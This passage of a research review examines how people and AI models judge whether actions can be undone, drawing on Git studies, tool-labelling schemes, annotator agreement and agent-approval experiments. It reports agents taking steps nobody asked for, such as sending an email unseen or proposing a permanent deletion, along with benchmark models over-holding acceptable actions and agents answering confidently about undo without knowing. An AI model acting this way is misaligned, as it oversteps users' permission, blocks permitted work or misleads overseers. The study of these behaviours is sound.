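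Going back one commit caused a different problem when a colleague had committed after the agent. It removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. Global undo causes the same problem in a shared document. When Waghmare and Sufi added a check that the agent's commit was still the latest, the system left the branch unchanged.

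These cases came from a set of 16 scenarios covering Git and SQLite, each run with two texts. They prove that exceptions exist but can't show how often programmers encounter them.

### What developers can do and what they fear

Researchers have studied what confuses programmers about Git and which tasks they fail, but have paid less attention to what programmers think they could recover. Perez De Rosso and Jackson came fairly close to studying this in 2015, when they gave 11 people a series of tasks in Git and in Gitless, a simpler system they had designed. The participants were students, researchers and software engineers. Ten described themselves as regular Git users and one as an expert.

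One task was to undo a commit that the participant hadn't yet pushed, as if it had never existed. Participants could use Git's help pages and anything on the web. Seven of the 11 succeeded with Git, and nine with Gitless. The four who failed with Git could have done the task with a single command. With so few people, the difference between the two systems could easily be chance. The researchers had also designed the tasks to be difficult in Git.

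The result measures skill rather than belief, so a participant who failed may still have known that the commit was reversible. But by the definition used for other actions, a reversal isn't available to someone who can't carry it out even with help pages. Perez De Rosso and Jackson stopped relying on participants' ratings of their own proficiency, partly because the ratings depended on how aware people were of what they didn't know.

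Interviews show that skilled programmers can be afraid of losing work. For *A Case of Computational Thinking*, Church, Söderberg and Elango interviewed five experienced Google engineers, who used various systems for recording versions of code. They also observed a team at the software company Autodesk for nine months as it moved to Git. Some people valued the "freedom to experiment", while others spoke of the "fear of losing everything". Two of the Google engineers avoided commands that would have suited their task better, because they weren't sure what would happen. Several people at Autodesk copied their files to another folder before using Git.

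If these people were copying work they had already committed, they underestimated what Git could restore. But even a well-informed user might copy uncommitted edits before a hard reset. The study doesn't link the copying to particular commands, so it doesn't show whether their caution was needed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the problem is a lack of knowledge. Isomöttönen and Cochez (2014), in *Challenges and Confusions in Learning Version Control with Git*, identified "lacking a mental model" as a major barrier, according to the paper *WatChat* (2024). Church and colleagues found that their participants could explain the basic concepts clearly and were still afraid. They attributed the fear to connections that Git doesn't show. For example, Git may report that a branch is "up-to-date" with the server when it is hundreds of commits behind, because it compares the branch only with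 what the programmer last fetched. Tom could have read that message just before he committed D, even though Priya had already pushed C. Both explanations may be right, since people learning Git could lack the concepts while professionals who know them still can't see what state their project is in.

### Complaints and rescue stories

Programmers use the website Stack Overflow to ask each other about problems they run into. Perez De Rosso and Jackson found 41 highly ranked questions there that matched the design problems they had identified in Git. They left out any question whose cause was unclear. They had examined 2,400 questions, according to a blog review with the same title as their paper, *Purposes, concepts, misfits, and a redesign of Git* (2016).

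Seven of the 41 questions, with about 1.1 million views between them, were about a "detached head". This happens when someone goes back to an old commit and starts working from there, so that their new commits belong to no branch. One of the seven was about how to get such commits back into the main branch. If the person switches to another branch, only the reflog leads back to the new commits, and Git may eventually delete them. They may not expect this, because they may think that committing has made their work safe.

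Another six questions were about backing up work, including how to combine Git with Dropbox. This concern was reasonable, because commits that exist only on a laptop are lost if the laptop is lost. View counts don't measure how many programmers hold a mistaken belief, because one person may return to the same page many times and people who have no trouble don't need to visit it.

Rescue stories are even weaker evidence. In *Some things are never truly lost*, Saidi (2026) describes accidentally deleting about two weeks of work, including 46 commits, and recovering it through Git. Saidi calls it a story about panic, so the loss may have seemed permanent at first. But a reader who doesn't know the difference between committed and uncommitted work could conclude from the title that Git can recover anything.

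### Rewriting history to remove a secret

Force-pushing is common. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) identified about 166.7 million force-pushes in 19.9 million code repositories, which are shared stores of a project's code and its history. Branches and other references that were force-pushed at least once were force-pushed 6.6 times on average. The researchers inferred force-pushes from breaks in the recorded sequence of pushes, so missing records could have led them to count some that never happened. Many of the rest were probably harmless, since programmers often force-push to a branch that nobody else uses.

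People sometimes rewrite a repository's history to make something unrecoverable. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) examined 111 million public repositories in the Software Heritage source code archive and found rewritten histories in 1.22 million of them. In a case study, the researchers found that people repeatedly rewrote history to remove private keys and other secrets they had committed by mistake.

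The study didn't ask these people whether they thought the secret was gone for good. Any who did underestimated what others could recover. The archive keeps the old history, and so may anyone who cloned the project while it still contained the secret. Priya's clone makes a colleague's force-push easy to repair, but it would also keep a password she had fetched, so anyone who removes a password from a public branch also needs to change it.

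## Do trained raters, tool labels and AI models agree on what is reversible?

Researchers can call a belief about reversibility mistaken only if they have a correct answer to compare it with. They could easily find out which phones a deleted message had disappeared from by checking the phones. Correct answers are harder to establish when raters have to sort many different actions by how reversible they are.

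### Sixteen annotators and five categories

After their workshops with 12 specialists, Zhang and colleagues tested their five categories on real phone actions. They asked 15 smartphone users to operate a remote iPhone and record actions that people might not want an AI agent to perform alone, such as changing account details. The users made 250 recordings. Sixteen trained annotators then studied the screens and a short description of each action, and answered questions about the action. They set aside 41 recordings that didn't show the whole action. They also labelled about 1,200 recordings from two older collections, mostly showing people browsing and searching.

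Two annotators judged each action, and a third settled any disagreement. On questions that allowed only one answer, the first two agreed at very different rates:

| Question | First two annotators agreed |
|---|---|
| Does the effect depend on outside conditions? | 98.1% |
| What happens if someone repeats the action? | 95.8% |
| Is the overall impact minimal, moderate or significant? | 95.0% |
| What does reversing the action leave behind? | 90.5% |
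| How reversible is the action? | 55.5% |

One likely reason for the low figure is that the five categories overlap. Cancelling an order, for example, can fit four of them. It takes several steps, it has a time limit because the customer has to do it before the order ships, it depends on the stage because it gets harder after shipping, and it needs outside help if the shop has to approve the return. An annotator could defend any of these answers but had to choose one.

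The annotators may also have disagreed because the screens left out facts they needed. For instance, a screen with a delete-account button may not show the provider's policy on restoring accounts. If two annotators guess differently about that policy, at least one of them is wrong about how the app works.

The 55.5% figure doesn't show which categories the annotators confused, so it can't settle which explanation matters more. They may have pictured the same events if one typically chose "several steps" and the other "several steps within a time limit", but probably not if one chose "instantly reversible" and the other "irreversible without outside help". Their 90.5% agreement on what a reversal leaves behind is weak evidence that they usually pictured the same outcome, because nearly all the actions may have had the same answer to that question. One AI model in the study matched 98% of those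 answers, which would be easy if nearly all of them were the same.

Some agreement is also luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the raters agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the annotators used all five categories equally often, they would agree by chance 20% of the time, and 55.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.44. If they put 70% of actions in one category and spread the rest evenly, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa only 0.09. Zhang and colleagues give only raw percentages, so the annotators may have agreed moderately well or barely more often than chance.

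### What the standard tool hints leave out

Software developers also label actions. Many AI agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A developer who offers a tool can attach four yes-or-no hints to it, which the standard's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
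- **Destructive:** the tool's changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it.
- **Idempotent:** calling the tool again with the same inputs is safe.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside parties or systems.

None of the hints covers whether anyone can undo an action. A developer could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending an email only adds a message, but the sender may be unable to get that message back. A tool that moves files to the trash might count as destructive even though the user can restore them with two clicks.

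If a developer leaves the hints out, the standard treats the tool as one that makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems. The hints are also unverified. A dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the standard requires applications to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted source.

Developers often leave the hints out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the hints for 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found that 26% of the tools had none. One publisher, which always fills in all four hints, supplied 45% of the tools. Without that publisher, 47% had no hints. The destructive hint is meaningless for read-only tools, and only 12.9% of all 98,291 tools had a destructive hint that applied.

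Even a full set of hints doesn't show whether a compensating action exists, whether the agent can check that an action took effect, or who will see the result. Trofimov and Novikov argue that such properties don't fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but charging a card twice takes the money twice. Knowing this doesn't tell you whether the customer can get the file or the money back.

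### Comparing the hints with a draft registry

Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own registry, which classes 536 tools on 20 MCP servers from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They translated the hints into the same classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other open-world tools became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 (hard to recover) and non-destructive tools became R1 (restorable). No combination of hints could produce R2 (compensable), because no hint covers compensation.

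They found comparable hints for 481 tools. The two labels differed for 118 of these, or about a quarter.

| Class in the registry | Tools compared | Hints gave the same class | Hints gave a higher class | Hints gave a lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 303 | 280 | 23 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
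| R4, irreversible | 98 | 73 | 0 | 25 |

Most of the matches are tools that change nothing. Of the 178 tools that the registry lists as changing something, the hints gave the same class for 83, or 47%. When the hints differed from the registry, they usually gave a higher class, largely because the translation treats every change to an outside system as irreversible. But ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had a read-only hint. An application that asked for approval from R2 upwards would treat 61 tools differently if it used the hints instead of the registry. It would skip the prompt for 20 tools that need one according to the registry, and add a prompt for 41 that don't.

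Either set of labels could be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi say their draft registry is not ground truth. They checked it on a sample of 150 tools, which included every tool they had labelled restorable or compensable. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 and left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

Sufi's ratings mostly matched the registry's labels at the two ends of the scale. They matched for 28 of 34 tools with no effect and 30 of 34 irreversible ones, but for only one of the 31 restorable tools. Sufi rated 15 of the other restorable tools compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. The overall match rate of about half understates agreement across the registry because the sample contained so many tools from the middle classes. If the rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74%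 of the labels would match, mainly because most of the tools only read data.

The review is weak evidence. For 139 of the 148 tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Waghmare and Sufi had planned for three people to rate the tools separately, but this didn't happen, so they report no kappa. They say the match rate neither estimates accuracy nor proves that their classes are invalid.

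Some of the mismatches came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. Two raters could disagree on these points even if both knew exactly what a tool does. Other mismatches were mistakes. For example, the AI rated a tool for searching a web page as having no effect because it overlooked an option that saves the results to a file.

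The recovery tests described earlier also show that some labels need conditions. The registry lists making a Git commit as restorable, with no exception for merges. It lists closing a browser as hard to recover, while Sufi rated it irreversible. Neither label is right for every browser and editor.

### How well AI models judge reversibility

Zhang and colleagues also tested AI models from 2024 on the same phone actions. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two models from Apple chose the same reversibility category as the annotators between 47% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. These models are long out of date. The first two annotators had often disagreed about the category, so a model marked wrong may have given the same answer as one of them.

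Newer models do better on a simpler question. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon read the source code of 366 MCP tools and decide whether each was destructive. The researchers had picked these tools from a larger set that a program had flagged as possibly destructive. The two models agreed on 89% of the 366 tools (kappa = 0.70).

Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and settled each label by discussion. They were sure about 56 of the tools, and the models' final label matched theirs for 51 of those (κ = 0.75). In all five mismatches, the models labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The written instructions may explain this, because they listed overwriting as a destructive action but also described destructive actions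 as hard to undo. A rater could call renaming a project destructive because it overwrites the old name, or not destructive because anyone who remembers the old name can type it in again.

The same models agreed more often when the code contained the answer. When asked what confirmation, if any, each tool required before it acted, they agreed on 95% of the tools (κ = 0.93), and their final answers matched the two people's for 58 of 60. In a separate test, both models were right about all 24 tools for which the researchers knew the answer. So the models could read the code well, and much of their disagreement about "destructive" probably came from how they interpreted the word.

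These results can't show how much models have improved since 2024, because none of the newer studies described here repeats the five-category test. Yao and colleagues asked models for a yes or no rather than one of five categories, and gave them source code instead of screenshots.

Another benchmark, *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), suggests that models still lean towards caution. It gave models 106 workplace scenarios and asked whether an agent should go ahead with an action or hold it for review. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the acceptable actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. The right answer depended on permission and evidence as well as reversibility, so these rates don't measure how well models judge reversibility.

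When three AI models labelled the benchmark's scenarios, all three gave the same answer 95.3% of the time (κ = 0.94). Three human raters agreed much less (κ = 0.69), and their majority verdict matched the official answer in 87.7% of scenarios. The models' higher agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes.

Companies already use model judgments to describe what agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the customers' calls directly. The registry lists 21% of its tools as irreversible. Both figures can be right because the registry counts each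 tool once, however rarely agents use it.

Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, but Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable. Under their definition, the share of irreversible actions could be lower than 0.8%.

### Errors of fact and disagreements about definitions

People can agree on every fact about an action and still label it differently because they use different thresholds for what counts as reversible. Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive. By that rule, a $200 cancellation fee could make the same booking irreversible for a student but compensable for a large company.

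*POLAR* gives each way of reversing an action a score from 0 to 1, chosen by its designers, and blocks actions that score below 0.80. Actions that could only be compensated for scored 0.81 or 0.855, so they narrowly passed. They made up 316 of the 979 plans that the system approved in one analysis. A cut-off of 0.90 would have blocked all 316, even though they would have been no harder to undo.

Whether people judge an action reversible also depends on whose reaction they count. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a company sends an offer to a supplier, the supplier acts on it, and the company then withdraws it. The offer no longer stands, but whatever the supplier did in the meantime remains. Two people could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the company had undone its action.

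The definition of "reversible" affects which beliefs described in earlier sections count as wrong. Most of the Skype users in the Bochum experiment were wrong under any definition, because they thought a message was still on the other phone when it was gone. Someone who says they can undo a purchase because the shop accepts returns may know what the shop will do, and would be wrong only if reversing an action requires exact restoration. AARP's question about reclaiming money sent in error falls between these cases, since some people may have been counting on a friend to return it.

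Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking for a prediction that they can check. They could ask "If you delete this file today, could you get it back next week, unchanged, without asking anyone for help?" This specifies the person, the deadline and the result, which "Is deleting this file reversible?" leaves open. More specific questions would also help explain the 55.5% figure. Pairs of annotators could answer separate questions about the number of steps, the time limit and the need for outside help. If they then agreed far more often, the overlapping categories probably caused the original disagreement. If they still disagreed, they probably didn't know how the apps worked.

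## Does believing an action can be undone make people readier to approve it?

Mistaken beliefs about the trash, sent messages and refunds matter for AI agents only if they affect what people let an agent do. A careful person should approve more actions when they think they could undo a mistake. People say they are warier of deletions and sent emails than of most other agent actions, but nobody seems to have tested whether believing an action can be undone changes what they approve.

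### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose an agent proposes an action that saves the user $5 and has a 2% chance of going wrong. If the user can undo an error for $10, the expected loss is 2% of $10, or $0.20, so approving makes sense. If the error is irreversible and costs $1,000, the expected loss is $20, four times the saving, so the user should refuse.

The rule is to approve when

*p* × *L* < *B*,

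where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is what an error costs and *B* is the benefit. A belief about reversibility is mostly a belief about *L*. If the user gets it wrong, they make the wrong decision:

| | An error costs $10 to undo | Nobody can undo an error, and it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User thinks they could undo it, and approves | Gains $4.80 on average | Loses $15 on average |
| User thinks they couldn't undo it, and refuses | Misses a gain of $4.80 | Avoids a loss of $15 |

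Here, a user loses about three times as much by overestimating reversibility as by underestimating it, so they should approve only if they are at least 76% confident that they could undo an error. But if an agent makes many requests and nearly all of them are for reversible actions, a user who always refuses could lose more overall than one who always approves.

A belief about reversibility doesn't always affect the decision. With the same costs and savings, the user should approve the action if the chance of an error is below 0.5% and refuse it if the chance is above 50%, whether or not they believe it can be undone. An experiment with an agent whose error rate falls in either range could therefore find that beliefs made no difference, even if every participant reasoned perfectly.

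Undo also helps only if the user notices the error in time. If they notice half of the agent's errors before the recovery window closes, an error costs $505 on average, and the expected loss is $10.10. They should then refuse, even though they are right that the trash keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Users can also check the agent's work before approving it. Suppose checking takes a dollar's worth of time and catches every error. A user who thinks they could undo an error for $10 has no reason to check, because checking would save only $0.20 on average. A user who thinks an error would be permanent should check, then approve the action if it looks right. Both users will usually approve, so their beliefs would affect how carefully they read the prompt rather than how often they approve.

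Few people do these sums when a prompt appears. The example shows what would be sensible, but evidence about real people is needed to tell whether they behave that way.

### When students wanted the agent to ask

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The researchers had labelled the tasks in advance by stakes and reversibility.

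| Task | Stakes | Label for reversibility | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | Irreversible | 3.80 | 2.40 |

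The students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email much more than before any other task. High stakes alone can't explain this, because the file check had the highest stakes and the lowest rating. One of the paper's headings gives irreversibility as the cause, but the researchers had labelled both tasks irreversible, so by their labels it can't explain the difference either.

The file check seems wrongly labeled as irreversible. Handing in the wrong version of an assignment might be irreversible, but the agent only said which file it thought was final, and the student could check the file and ignore the advice. If the file check counts as reversible, the email is the only irreversible task, and irreversibility could explain the ratings after all.

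The email was also the only task in which the agent contacted another person. A student might want to approve an email because they can't take it back, because a professor will read it, or because it goes out in their name. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others independently while keeping the stakes the same. For example, an agent could post a notice that its author can withdraw before anyone reads it, or permanently delete a private file.

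The quality of the email may have mattered too. Students rated the agent's success at 3.70 for the email and 4.80 for the file check, and someone disappointed by an email has good reason to want to see the next one before it is sent. They also gave their ratings after the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, which all 20 mentioned as a concern. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have paused for a review. Reading a short draft takes little time, so a student could want to see it and still expect to approve it.

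Some students objected even to an easily reversed action. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, which they could have deleted in seconds. The researchers describe a similar reaction, "delegation regret", in which a person is satisfied with the result but wishes the agent hadn't acted without permission. Being able to undo an action may do little for someone who wanted to be asked first.

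In a study at Apple, twenty people gave instructions to what they thought was an agent but was really a researcher in another room, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents*. They wanted more control over purchases, changes to account or payment details, and messages to other people. These actions differ in reversibility, but they all have consequences outside the task window. Participants who didn't know an interface well also wanted the agent to pause for confirmation when little was at risk, so unfamiliarity can also make people cautious.

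### What software practitioners say about deletion

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. But 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access.

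These answers are what one would expect if people cared about reversibility, because reading a file leaves it intact and deleting it may not. The same concern could explain why 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, since a leak can't be undone even though reading the data changes nothing on the computer. But people who cared only about privacy would give the same answer.

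One interviewee said they reduced the risk by questioning deletion requests, preferring to carry out justified deletions themselves, and relying on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. In the $5 example, taking over the deletion would make an error less likely but no easier to undo, while having a backup would reduce the harm from an error by making the deletion more reversible.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that people consider whether they can undo an action when deciding about permissions. That is plausible, but the survey figures for deletion don't test it, because they cover deleting files in general. A developer who would refuse to let an agent run `rm` might let it move the same files to the trash. Another might refuse both, even with a recent backup, because restoring the files would interrupt their work.

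The survey also shows why beliefs about reversibility might have little effect in practice. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

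People who approve requests without reading them may have stopped reading because they believe Git can undo anything the agent does. That belief would then affect every approval, even though they don't consider whether each particular action is reversible. The survey can't distinguish these people from those who are just tired of clicking.

### Approving a permanent deletion nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recorded decisions as well as preferences. The study analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were part of its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, including one to "permanently delete an old work timesheet".

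Each participant worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model had already approved some actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then saw prompts only for the kinds they had set to "ask".

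| Unrequested action | Approved when people decided on everything | Approved when a model screened actions first | Approved when people set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
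| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |

In every arrangement, more than a third of the people who saw the deletion prompt approved it, although nobody had asked for the deletion and the prompt said it was permanent.

In the first group, the deletion got exactly as many approvals as travel insurance, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. These actions differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that people ignored reversibility. Participants may have weighed the permanence of deleting an old timesheet against its low value and ended up about as willing to delete it as to spend $12. The purchase prompts also contained no information about refunds, so participants may have disagreed about whether the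 insurance was reversible.

The groups were also small. With 12 approvals from 34 people, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 52%, so a moderate difference in approval between the deletion and the insurance could easily have gone unnoticed.

The public post had the lowest approval rate under all three arrangements, lower even than permanently deleting a timesheet. The user could delete the post later, though some people would already have read it, but couldn't recover the timesheet. Reversibility alone therefore doesn't explain the approval rates. As in the student study, people may care more about whether others will see an action than whether they can undo it.

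Yan also included a reversible deletion, in which the assistant moved a promotional email to the trash. It is hard to compare with the timesheet deletion, because moving the email was part of the assigned task and deleting the timesheet was not. That difference could matter a great deal, since participants in the first group approved 94% of the actions that belonged to the task and 40% of those that didn't.

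Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found a similar effect with the action unchanged. Three computer science students judged whether an agent should go ahead in short scenarios. In some pairs of scenarios, the only difference was whether the user had asked for the action. When the user had, 80.6% of the students' votes favored going ahead, compared with 52.8% when the user had asked for something narrower. If Yan's participants approved moving items to the trash more often than deleting them permanently, this effect might explain the whole difference.

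In the third group, 59% of those asked approved the deletion, the highest rate of the three. Six of the group's 35 members never saw the prompt because they had set deletion to "allow" or "never". Even if all six had refused, the approval rate would have been 49% (17 of 35), still higher than in the other two groups. Yan can't say why people who had set rules approved more, though they might have felt that choosing "ask" had already protected them. The three arrangements didn't change what participants knew about restoring the timesheet, so the difference isn't evidence about reversibility.

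Yan's results also suggest that people sometimes approve actions they had said they would "never" allow. Before the simulated day, participants said which of several actions the assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. Participants in the third group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unrequested actions to which they had answered "never". Some of the software practitioners who say they would never let an agent delete files might likewise approve a deletion if the file looked unimportant.

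People may also be quicker to approve in a simulation. The timesheet didn't exist, so nobody could lose anything by deleting it. Participants in the first group spent about eight seconds on each decision, which is long enough to read a one-line prompt but not to find out whether an employer keeps a copy of old timesheets. Yan didn't ask whether participants believed the deletion was final. Some may have assumed, as with cloud storage, that a company never really deletes anything.

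### Does having undo make people bolder?

If people approve actions more readily when they think they can undo mistakes, they should also take more risks in their own work when they have an undo command. Rasch and colleagues found some evidence of this in the virtual-reality experiment in which pairs of people stacked blocks into towers. All 32 participants built both with and without undo, and the researchers collected their comments after each round.

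Without undo, one participant said there was "no room for errors" and another called mistakes "devastating". Some said they had acted more thoughtfully, which they described as both good and bad. When they had a command that undid their own latest moves, one said they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and another had the "confidence to take risks". Participants also rated it easier to recover from mistakes with this command than without any undo.

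The researchers conclude that undo encouraged people to take more risks when building. The comments support this, but the experiment did not measure risk directly. The researchers could have recorded how far each block overhung the one below, or how often people placed a block on a tower that was already swaying.

The final height of the towers doesn't show whether being able to undo changes made people take more risks. No kind of undo reliably produced taller towers than having none. The only significant difference among the four conditions was between two kinds of undo. Towers averaged 3.38 metres when either person could reverse the latest change, whoever made it, and 2.82 metres when people had to pick out single blocks to undo. Undo might still have led people to take more risks, because a risky tower can either end up very tall or collapse.

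Participants picked up fewer blocks by hand when they could undo moves. They averaged 27.4 grabs without undo, 24.2 when they could reverse their own latest moves, and 23.4 when they could reverse anyone's. The count doesn't show whether they were more decisive or simply used undo to put back blocks they would otherwise have had to pick up.

Taking more risks is sensible when undo works. In the $5 example, a user who could undo an error for $10 was right to approve without checking. But if the user carries that habit over to an action they can't undo, they won't be looking for errors when an error costs $1,000. The tower builders didn't face this danger because they had tried each undo command beforehand, so they had little reason to hold a false belief about it.

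Approving an agent's action also differs from stacking a block in how soon a mistake becomes apparent. A builder sees a tower fall and can undo the move immediately, but a person who lets an agent reorganise a folder may discover a missing file weeks later. So even if undo made people bolder with the blocks, it might not make them readier to approve an action whose mistakes they may not notice in time to undo.

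### The same purchase with and without returns

To test whether reversibility affects approval, researchers need to vary reversibility and keep everything else the same. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, came close to this with online shopping. Fifteen people read descriptions of a shopper, a product and the shopper's instructions to an agent. They imagined being the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do without checking with them, from not buying, through asking first, to buying automatically.

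Two versions had the same product and request, but the shopper could return the product in one and the sale was final in the other. Other versions changed the price, the amount of information about the product, or the time left to buy it. The researchers report that what people would allow shifted sharply with each of these factors. People agreed with each other most about reversibility, and least about price and whether the product suited the shopper.

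This is the best evidence so far that people are readier to let an agent act when they can reverse the result. It concerns purchases, though, and people may think differently about files and messages. The 15 participants, two of whom co-wrote the paper, were also imagining someone else's purchases, so a mistake would have cost them nothing.

Even when a product could be returned, suited the shopper, had a normal price and came with full information, people ruled out an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers. In most of those 37, they would have let the agent buy the product if it asked first. They may have wanted to avoid the trouble of returning it, or just to make the decision themselves.

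People's limits also differed in fairly consistent ways. Given 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple statistical model could predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in other cases, with a median accuracy of 79%. An average effect of reversibility could therefore hide differences between people who care about it a great deal and people who hardly notice it.

Shimizu and colleagues told participants whether they could return the product, so nobody had to rely on assumptions about the shop's policy. The study therefore shows how people respond to a return policy they have just read, but not what happens when a prompt says only "Buy these shoes?" and the user wrongly assumes that the shop takes returns.

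*DelegationBench* has similar pairs for other kinds of action. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or to delete the image permanently. Pochampally designed 12 such pairs to test reversibility and another 12 to test stakes, mainly to see how AI models respond. Most of the models acted less often when they couldn't undo the action.

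Even on paper, it is hard to create pairs that differ only in reversibility. A later review found that 13 of those 24 pairs also differed in some other way, such as whether the agent could complete the task at all. The pairs would need to be corrected before anyone used them to study people. The three students who judged the pairs had technical training, so their answers wouldn't show how most users decide.

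### An experiment that would answer the question

No study found so far has changed whether people believe an action can be undone while keeping the action the same. A survey could ask people whether they think they can undo an action and whether they would approve it, but a link between the two answers would be hard to interpret. Experienced programmers, for example, may know more about Git and also trust agents more. Wanting to approve an action may also lead people to persuade themselves that they could undo it.

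Random assignment would avoid both problems. Researchers could simply tell one group that a deletion is reversible and another that it isn't, but one of the groups would then be hearing something false. A more natural method would rely on people's habit, seen in the Bochum messaging experiment, of expecting one app to work like another. The experiment could run like this:

1. Each participant writes several short texts in an online folder, and will earn a bonus for each useful text that is still there a week later.
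2. They practise deleting other files in one of two storage services, chosen at random. One keeps deleted files in a trash folder, and the other destroys them at once.
3. The researchers move everyone's texts to a third service, which looks like the other two and doesn't explain what happens to deleted files.
4. An agent offers to tidy the folder and asks, in the same words for everyone, to delete some files that it considers duplicates. Approving saves the participant a few minutes of sorting.
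5. The researchers record whether the participant approves, refuses or opens the files first, and how long they take.

Everyone would face the same request about the same kind of file, so any difference between the groups would come from what they had learned. Before the agent's request, a randomly chosen half of each group should also predict whether they could restore a deleted text the following week without help. Their answers would show whether the practice had changed what people believed. The other half shouldn't get this question, because it might prompt them to think about recovery.

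Practising with permanent deletion might make people more cautious about everything. To check for this, the agent could also ask to do something unrelated, such as sorting the files alphabetically. If the two groups differed just as much on that request, the practice would have changed their general caution rather than their belief about undo.

The researchers could also give participants different figures for how often the agent makes mistakes. If people weigh costs as in the $5 example, their beliefs about whether an action can be undone should matter most when the error rate is moderate, and hardly at all when the agent is almost always right or almost always wrong. If these beliefs matter equally at every error rate, people are probably following a simpler rule, such as "never approve anything permanent".

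The experiment would need more people than the studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 35% to 50%, it would need about 170 people in each group, compared with 34 to 44 in Yan's. If the practice changed the beliefs of only half the participants, the difference in approvals would be about half as large, and each group would need to be roughly four times as large.

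A second version could have the agent delete files from a folder that colleagues also use. This would separate reversibility from visibility to others, which the student study could not do. If people with different beliefs about undo approved equally often and read equally carefully in both versions, correcting those beliefs would probably not change what they let agents do, though it could still help them recover files afterwards.

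## What happens when an AI agent is wrong about what can be undone?

When an agent makes a mistake, the easiest way for a user to find out whether they can reverse it is to ask the agent. The agent will usually answer even when it doesn't know, so the same software that made the mistake may also give the user a false belief about whether they can undo it.

### A deleted database that was still there

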